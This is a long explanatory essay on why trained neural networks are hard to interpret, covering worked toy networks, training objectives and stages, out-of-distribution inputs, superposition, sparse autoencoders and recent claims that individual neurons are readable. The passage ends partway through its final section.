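# Why trained neural networks are hard to interpret, and how training data and objectives shape their behaviour on unseen inputs

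## What training produces, and what counts as an unseen input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Modern generative models have between a billion and a trillion weights, according to Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) in *Controllable AI*. Anyone with a copy of the model can print every weight, but working out what the weights jointly compute is much harder. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

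Some researchers try to work back from a network's weights to the algorithm it runs, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Others explain the network's behaviour by the data it trained on and its objective, the quantity that training pushed up or down. Both approaches have capable critics. The disagreement matters most for inputs unlike anything in the training data, because there is no record of how the network behaved on such inputs.

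### A network small enough to compute by hand

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative sums into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next:

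$$h^{(\ell)} = \sigma(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)})$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ holds the biases, and $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar nonlinear function. Without $\sigma$, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, publishes a set of tiny networks as test cases for interpretability. The smallest one in ARC's *AlgZoo* that it walks through has two neurons and ten weights. ARC also built a tidier version by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. It takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and runs the same two neurons, P and Q, once for each number:

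- Step 1: P = ReLU(*a*) and Q = ReLU(−*a*).
- Step 2: new P = ReLU(−P + Q + *b*) and new Q = ReLU(P − Q − *b*).
- Output: the score for "first" is new P − new Q, and the score for "second" is new Q − new P. The higher score is the answer.

| Input (*a*, *b*) | P, Q after step 1 | P, Q after step 2 | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | first |
| (5, 3) | 5, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | second |
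| (−4, 1) | 0, 4 | 5, 0 | 5, −5 | first |

The rule is not obvious even with every number visible. Both "give the position of the smaller number" and "say first unless *a* is above 4" fit all three rows. Algebra shows which rule the network follows. After step 1, Q − P equals −*a* whatever the sign of *a*, so the new P is ReLU(*b* − *a*) and the new Q is ReLU(*a* − *b*). The score for "first" is therefore *b* − *a*, which means the network gives the position of the smaller number.

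The trained version has less convenient weights and gets about one in 13,000 random pairs wrong. Two coefficients that should be equal match only to about one part in 2,000, so the errors fall in narrow regions where the two numbers are almost equal. ARC derived the error rate from the weights by mapping the plane of possible inputs region by region, but the number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper. The largest of these models that ARC "more-or-less" understands has 32 weights. The next one it worked on seriously has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC can describe roughly what five of its sixteen neurons compute, but it has no adequate account of most of the others, which have denser connections.

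The algebra supplied names for P and Q by showing that P holds the positive part of *a* and Q holds the negative part. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to computer memory with the variable names missing. A weight is meaningless to someone who does not know what the activations at its two ends stand for, just as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Testing every input does not solve this problem, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. The weights are a finite description of the network, but they are useful only if someone can interpret them.

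### Just enough about transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest as a running sum. Each token has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream, computes something and adds the result back. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of ordinary neurons like P and Q and work on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. To write text, a program picks a next token, appends it and runs the model again.

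A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This is one reason to expect different properties of the text to share dimensions, which is called superposition. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special role, because one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons are different because the ReLU acts on each of them separately, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons are meaningful.

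### Loss and gradient descent

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network is doing, the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

with $\theta$ standing for all the weights and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

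Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. For example, suppose a network has one weight *w* and outputs *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right output is 6, and the loss is the squared error. At *w* = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16, and the slope is −16. A step with $\eta$ = 0.1 moves *w* to 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and lowers the loss to 0.64.

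The update uses the slope of the loss and doesn't specify how the network should reach its answers. A weight with no effect on any training output has a slope of zero, so it keeps its random starting value.

### Three stages of training

Language models go through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with its own data and objective. Most companies don't release the data. The Allen Institute for AI released everything for the family of models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from that family can serve as the example. Its developers split fine-tuning into two stages.

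| Stage | Data | Objective | In Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A vast general collection of text | Predict the next token | A mix of 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Prompts with good answers | Predict the next token | 2.25 million examples |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | A better and a worse answer to the same prompt | Raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse | 200,000 pairs |
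| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, plus the model's own answers | Maximise a reward | Maths, code, instruction-following and chat prompts |

The pretraining mix is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% code, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%. The team chose these proportions by training many small models on different mixes and estimating which mix would score best. It also filtered for English, and repeated the code about three times and the mathematical web pages more than four times. Other AI models wrote most of the answers in the fine-tuning examples.

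One fine-tuning result shows why data and objective should be distinguished. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model further on answers from another model, Qwen 3 32B, its performance fell. When they paired such answers with worse ones from a much smaller Qwen model and trained on the contrast, performance rose. The good answers were of the same kind both times, but the training objective was different.

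Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which commonly comes from one of two sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* describes the older one, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the objective. For maths and code, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In both cases the model trains on answers that its current weights generate, so it produces part of its own training data. Training longer on the same reward can raise some test scores and lower others. When the Olmo team extended its run from 750 steps to 2,300, the score on one test of instruction-following rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on a test of general chat fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

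### Three ways for an input to be new

The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples come, and how often each kind occurs. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data contained rarely or never, so being out of distribution is a matter of degree. For example, Olmo 3's pretraining filter kept English documents, but about 97,000 of its fine-tuning examples come from a multilingual collection. A question in Finnish is unlike most of the model's training data, but it is not clearly out of distribution. The training stages also differ from one another, so a request can be common on the web but rare in the fine-tuning data.

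The least novel unseen input is a new sample of a familiar kind, such as another random pair for the two-neuron network or another news article for a language model. Developers measure performance on such inputs by testing the network on examples held back from training. A good score is evidence of how the network will perform on further inputs from the same source, but only if each type of input appears as often as it did in the test. ARC's trained network errs once in 13,000 random pairs. It would err often on a test made up entirely of near-ties, even though any of those pairs could have appeared in training.

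A new combination of familiar elements is harder for a network, and no dataset can cover all the combinations. Sharkey and colleagues cite research on image networks that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A photo of a fish without fingers, or of fingers without a fish, combines familiar elements in a new way, and the network's response depends on whether it represents the two separately.

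Other unseen inputs are new kinds of situation, with no real counterpart in training. The two-neuron network has no output for "third", so its failure is obvious when it is given three numbers. A language model, however, produces fluent text whatever the prompt, and its output may not show when a prompt is unlike anything in training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) add in *You Are What You Eat* that advanced AI systems may push the world into conditions far from anything in their training data. The line between new kinds of situation and new combinations is blurry, since almost any situation has some familiar parts.

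### Two questions, and why they are linked

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can understand the inside of a trained network. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which understanding means being able to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers also disagree about whether the training data and objective already determine what a network does on new inputs. If they did, one could predict its behaviour from them without examining the weights.

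The two-neuron network shows how the questions connect. Suppose someone trains it only on pairs whose first number is positive. Q is then zero after step 1 on every training example, so the two weights that multiply Q in step 2 never affect an output. Flip the sign of both:

- New P = ReLU(−P − Q + *b*) and new Q = ReLU(P + Q − *b*).

On the training data, this second network has exactly the same outputs and loss as the first. But on (−4, 1), step 1 gives P = 0 and Q = 4, step 2 gives 0 and 3, and the network wrongly answers "second". The altered network compares P + Q, the absolute value of *a*, with *b*, and gradient descent on the loss alone would never correct this.

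Real training often includes weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. This would eventually break the tie between the two networks, but not in favour of the intended rule. With both unused weights at zero, the network ignores a negative *a* and only checks whether *b* is positive, so it gets (−4, −1) wrong. The full training recipe may well determine the behaviour here, but the examples and the task description alone do not. Someone who knows the data can see that it doesn't cover negative numbers, and anyone who can also read the ten weights can work out how the network will handle them without testing it.

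Larger networks can differ internally in less contrived ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by turning the coordinates of each pixel into a colour. One came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search with no fixed target, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. Because the input is only a position, each neuron's activation can be displayed as an image. These images showed that the evolved network built the skull from fairly separate, reusable parts, which were scattered and tangled together in the trained network. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network was much better at producing meaningful variations of the picture.

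This is good evidence that matching behaviour does not imply matching mechanisms. It is weaker evidence about unseen inputs, because the picture covers every input the networks can receive and their outputs match on all of them. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that tangled representations hurt large models wherever training examples are sparse.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues go further, arguing that data shapes a network's internal structure and that this structure determines how the network generalises. Networks with equal training loss can therefore behave differently on new inputs (the problem of underspecification), and neither the training recipe nor a test score is enough to assure safety. They also consider two opposing views. The first is that trial and error will continue to suffice, as it has for most of machine learning so far. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering,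 but accidents made theory necessary as engineers pushed them to higher pressures. The second is that the understanding they want is out of reach. They point to recent progress in interpretability, but concede that it is "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is intractable.

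## The case that networks are hard to read because concepts share neurons

ARC's two-neuron network became readable once algebra had given P and Q a meaning. Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage and others, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, argue that most neurons in large networks have no such meaning. On their view, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts and each concept involves many neurons. They think the concepts are still present as directions in the space of activations, but that these directions are hard to find.

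### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image-recognition network Inception v1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, however, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples from image networks. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When that neuron is active, an observer can't tell which of the four is present, and a weight leading out of it has no single meaning.

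Two studies from 2023 tried to measure how common the problem is. Bricken and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One team member then rated neurons, and the learned features the team hoped would replace them, on a 14-point rubric without knowing which were which. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the neuron and the neuron's effect on the output. The examples came from the whole range of activation, because many neurons look easy to interpret if one inspects only their strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

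Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, wrote a short explanation, and then used it to predict the neuron's activations on text. The score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI counted a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, with a score of at least 0.8. Cammarata said about 1.7% were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each explanation as a claim that a neuron activates on every text about some concept and on no others. It found high error rates even among the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in.

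These figures depend on the explainer as well as on the neurons. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so the 1.7% figure may reflect the limits of the tools available in 2023 as much as the neurons in GPT-2. The human rater's zeros are harder to attribute to a weak explainer, but they come from a small sample of neurons in a very small model.

### When two features should share a dimension

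Olah, Elhage and their colleagues start from the idea that a network represents a feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic") as a direction. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activations are the sum of all the $x_i W_i$. A direction can coincide with a single neuron or combine many neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network that shows why directions might outnumber dimensions. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each is absent with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and then estimates the original list from them:

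$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ sets how heavily the loss weights an error on feature $i$. Each off-diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ is the dot product of two features' directions, so it measures how much one feature contributes to the reading for another. Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted contributions interference.

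The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present. The network can give the whole dimension to feature 1 and output a constant for feature 2. The best constant is the feature's average strength, $p/2$, and the expected loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. Alternatively, the network can give the two features opposite directions, +1 and −1. If only one is present, the reading for the other is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. If both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, they partly cancel and the average loss is 1/3. The expected loss is therefore $p^2/3$.

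Sharing has the lower loss whenever $p$ is below 4/7. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing has the lower loss only when $p$ is below 0.16, because it also causes errors on the more important feature. Without the ReLU, the negative reading for an absent feature would count as an error, and storing more features than the network has dimensions would not reduce the loss.

Elhage and colleagues made this comparison by calculation and with trained networks, and found that the best arrangement switches abruptly as sparsity or importance changes. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the network kept only the five most important features when all 20 were always present. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions first and the most important ones last.

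### Five features in two dimensions

When a model is trained to represent five equally important features in two dimensions, and each feature is present 5% of the time, the features' directions form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap is cos 72° = 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 between features two steps apart. In the table, the features are numbered in order around the pentagon, and every feature that is present has a strength of 1.

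| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5, before bias | After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5, 0.19 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is present alone, its two neighbours each read 0.31. The bias removes both false readings but also lowers the true one to 0.69. Trained networks compensate by making the directions 20% longer and using a bias of −0.45, which brings the true reading back to 1.

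A false signal now appears only when both neighbours of an absent feature are present and their strengths add up to more than 1. In the last row, the arrows for features 2 and 5 add up to an arrow that points exactly along feature 1, so the output shows feature 1, which is absent, and misses the two that are present. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, a given pair of neighbours occurs together on one input in 400, and two or more of the five features occur together on about 2.3% of inputs. If each feature were present half the time, those figures would be one in four and 81%, which is why only sparse features can share neurons.

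Suppose the two dimensions are neurons and feature 1 points straight up. The horizontal neuron's value is then 0.95 for feature 2, 0.59 for feature 3, −0.59 for feature 4 and −0.95 for feature 5. Like the citation-and-Korean neuron, it responds to several features, although the network represents all five separately and recovers them correctly on most inputs.

The pentagon arrangement causes little error in training only because features 2 and 5 rarely occur together there. If they often occurred together in new inputs, the same weights would regularly produce the false signal in the last row, even though each feature would be familiar on its own. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence that superposition is linked to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail.

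### From the toy to real networks

A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions could therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions, with overlaps much smaller than the 0.31 in the two-dimensional example. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may behave like a noisy copy of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

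They are cautious about this step. When they stored hundreds of features in 30 dimensions, the directions again formed shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, but they thought this was probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model. The toy model also receives its features as separate inputs that are sparse by construction, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model. So the experiment shows that gradient descent can produce superposition, but researchers infer its presence in language models from polysemantic neurons and from the success of methods that assume features are directions.

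Some of the view's current supporters are less hesitant. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, say there is "ample evidence" that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, arguing that interference everywhere would add too much noise and that the stream needs compression much more. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, which is consistent with the second point. If Linsefors is right, superposition is real but doesn't explain why neurons look polysemantic.

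### Other reasons why a neuron can look mixed

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but several others don't involve a shortage of dimensions. A network may have room for all its features without lining them up with its neurons. For example, it could multiply two numbers using the identity $xy = \frac{1}{4}[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2]$. Some neurons would then respond to the sum and others to the difference, and each would look like a mixture of $x$ and $y$. Rotating the coordinates would separate $x$ from $y$, but no rotation can separate the five directions in the pentagon, because there are only two axes to line them up with.

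A network might also use codes in which features are not directions. A neuron could stand for one thing at low activation and another at high activation, so that the size of the activation matters as well as the direction. Or a network could number eight animals from 0 to 7 in binary and give each of the three digits a neuron. Each neuron would then be active for four animals with nothing in common, and only the full pattern would identify the animal. Such codes are possible in principle, but it is unclear how often training produces them. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the concept it represents, as a neuron that responds to bats and whales would to someone who had never heard of mammals.

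Bricken and colleagues found that the training objective can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. They consider a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is active only in A, the network can predict the next token with certainty in A but must split its prediction evenly over three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active in both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69.

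This example came from a failed project in which Bricken and colleagues tried to train readable models by forcing activations to be very sparse. In the extreme case, they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The team concluded that architecture alone wouldn't produce a fully readable language model and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

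### Scattered facts and shifting representations

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, identify three obstacles behind the field's move away from neurons, one of which is that neurons are polysemantic. They dispute how serious the three are, but the other two would remain even if every neuron responded to a single thing.

Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. If thirty neurons each add a little to the probability of "Paris" after a question about the capital of France, switching off any one of them changes almost nothing, and someone who studies the neurons one at a time will not find where the fact is stored. Removing or correcting the fact is just as hard. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

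Representations also appear to change from layer to layer. If a concept has one direction in layer 10 and another in layer 20, a researcher can't use the labels from layer 10 to interpret layer 20. The researcher would have to label every layer separately and then match the labels across layers, and tracing a computation through the whole network would depend on getting all those matches right.

### Sparse autoencoders

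If features are sparse directions, a second network might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the model under study and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

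$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Each entry of the list $f$ is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the list is longer than $x$, often many times longer. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second adds up the feature activations, which penalises descriptions with more total activity.

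The second term makes the problem solvable by selecting among the infinitely many ways to describe a two-dimensional vector in terms of five directions. For example, a vector of length 0.62 along feature 1 of the pentagon could mean that feature 1 is present at 0.62, or that features 2 and 5 are both present at 1. The term equals 0.62λ for the first description and 2λ for the second, so training favours the first. This is usually correct for sparse features, but the method provides no way to detect the exceptions.

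The penalty also makes the reconstruction too weak. For a single feature with true strength 1, $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. He and colleagues use a newer design that avoids this by penalising the number of active features instead of their total strength. It sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. The median score for these features was 12 on the rubric that gave the median neuron 0. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches this feature. Its direction puts substantial weight on 27 neurons, and the neuron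 that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second transformer with different random starting weights had a nearly identical feature.

This is good evidence that some directions are far more meaningful than single neurons and that the model uses them, but it doesn't show that the dictionary as a whole is the right one. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They suspect that a dictionary of unlimited size would converge on an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise coarsely. But the method can't check this, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues,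 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

One test of a dictionary is to run the model with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the real activations and see how much worse it predicts text. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines the usual score, the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\hat{x}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{x}}$$

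CE is the model's prediction loss when the activations are set to zero, replaced with the reconstruction, or left unchanged. The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79%, so replacing the activations with its reconstruction increased the loss 21% as much as setting them to zero. A dictionary with 131,072 features, or 256 per neuron, recovered 94.5%.

A high percentage of loss recovered can be misleading, because deleting activations is so destructive. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, which rises to 11 when its residual stream is set to zero. Recovering 95% of that increase still leaves the loss 0.43 too high, so the model gives the right token about a third less probability on a typical prediction. Bricken and colleagues also expect the remaining few per cent to be the hardest to recover, with growing numbers of rare features accounting for less and less of the loss. Size is also a problem,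 since they calculate that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters.

A reconstruction that closely matches a model's activations numerically does not always preserve the model's performance. In 2026, He and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. With few exceptions, the reconstructions captured a large share of the variation in the activations at every depth. But they preserved performance well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and then gradually better in the deeper layers. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 generally improved the model's predictions but barely changed the numerical fit. A likely reason is that squared error weights every direction equally, while later layers may rely heavily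 on directions that vary little.

Part of the shortfall can be fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces some of it to a few extremely large activations, which make certain tokens attract attention regardless of content. The paper removes the direction along which activations vary most, trains the autoencoder on what remains, and adds the removed component back afterwards. This reduced the error on the remaining content in every model tested, by between 0.8% and 33.9%. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* replaces the encoder's fixed nonlinear function with a learned one and lowers the reconstruction error in all eight of its main comparisons, with nearly the same number of active features. Both methods improve the fit, but the Qwen3 results are a reason not to treat better fit as proof of better features.

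### Whether the features are good for anything

The features give some control over models. He and colleagues looked for features that were active while a Qwen3 model refused a request, and found that some could push the model towards refusing. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This test is crude, but it is enough to show that the features affect what the model writes.

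A harder test is whether sparse autoencoders do a useful job better than simpler methods. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They compared a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation dimension from labelled examples and adds up the weighted values, with a probe that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the autoencoder probe to do well on new kinds of input, because using a few meaningful features should leave less room to fit accidental patterns in the training examples.

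The training data included harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are text added to get past a model's safety training. It also included harmless prompts that quoted harmful text, for instance to ask how many words it contained. The test on new inputs used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless framings, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

| Probe | Training data | New kinds of input |
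|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the real activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted well | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations also did significantly worse on the new inputs, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. After these results and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also cites the growing number of negative results as a reason to doubt that the method recovers meaningful features.

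The results are stronger evidence against the autoencoder than against superposition. The autoencoder may have failed to recover a feature for harmful intent, or the model may have no single feature for it, in which case the linear probe succeeded by combining many features. Smith and colleagues could not tell which, and they doubt whether a definite set of "true concepts" exists inside a model at all. That doubt is a more serious challenge to the view of Olah, Elhage and their colleagues than a low score on one task, because their plan for reading networks depends on such a set existing.

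A linear probe also has limits that its score doesn't reflect. It finds only what someone has already thought to label, and it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the information. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, which helped Smith and colleagues. Autoencoder features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts in their first dataset differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed the difference before it could skew the probes' results. This advantage may be small, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 comparison across many datasets, found that simple methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well, and that adding autoencoder features to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent gain.

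## The case that individual neurons can already be read

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that a network's own neurons were unreadable. If that belief was wrong, autoencoders are an unnecessary step that loses information. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that it was wrong in an October 2026 essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis. He had helped to establish the older view as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made Inception V1's cat-and-car neuron famous and of OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2. He now describes neurons as "clean", meaning that the things a neuron responds to are usually related, even if it has more than one job. In his view, researchers can therefore study neurons and their connections directly.

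### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

The early work on Inception V1 relied on feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of a synthetic picture in small gradient steps until the picture activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The network's training photos included many cats and dogs, so the synthetic pictures tended to pick up whiskers and fur even when the neuron was detecting something else. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, by the journalist 高 (2026), describes how Cammarata's team changed the method. They made the synthetic pictures activate the network more like real photos do, and also looked for what suppressed the neuron most.

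They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the nose of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The flames and the spray support this explanation because describing the neuron as a detector of "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. Cats and cars alone would be weaker evidence, since it is easy to find something that two objects have in common after the fact.

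The other classic example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector in one layer seemed to feed a set of dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car signal in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. His team traced the connections, cut some of them, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera and look symmetrical. The car signal passes through them on its way to separate circuits for cars and dogs. This was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah showed, and he knows of no other published example.

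If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real network is not superposition. The mixed neurons in language models are still separate evidence for it, and the toy model did not depend on Inception V1.

### When a network runs short of neurons

高 estimates that researchers could interpret only about 5% of the neurons in Inception V1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers overflow. He reports that with the changes newer architectures include to help deep layers learn, and with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret.

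He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car. In a larger one, several neurons replace it, each responding to a specific kind. The theory of superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will start to combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

In a harsher test, one layer of Inception V1 was cut from 480 neurons to 10 and the network was retrained from scratch. That layer has no residual stream that would let information bypass it. According to 高, all ten neurons were still interpretable, but each responded to a wider range of patterns. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a more complicated set. Features from a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly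 than the original neurons, the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues found in their small language model.

These experiments conflict with the toy model less than they seem to. In the toy model, sharing a dimension helps only when features are sparse, and curves appear in almost every photo. The toy model's features are also unrelated by design, so it has no similar features to merge. Kinds of car are much sparser than curves and resemble each other, so the comparison across sizes is better evidence that real networks merge related concepts before they mix unrelated ones, at least in image recognition.

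### Neurons that branch out

Many neurons do respond to several things, and Cammarata explains most of them by a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron first detects one thing, then also related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

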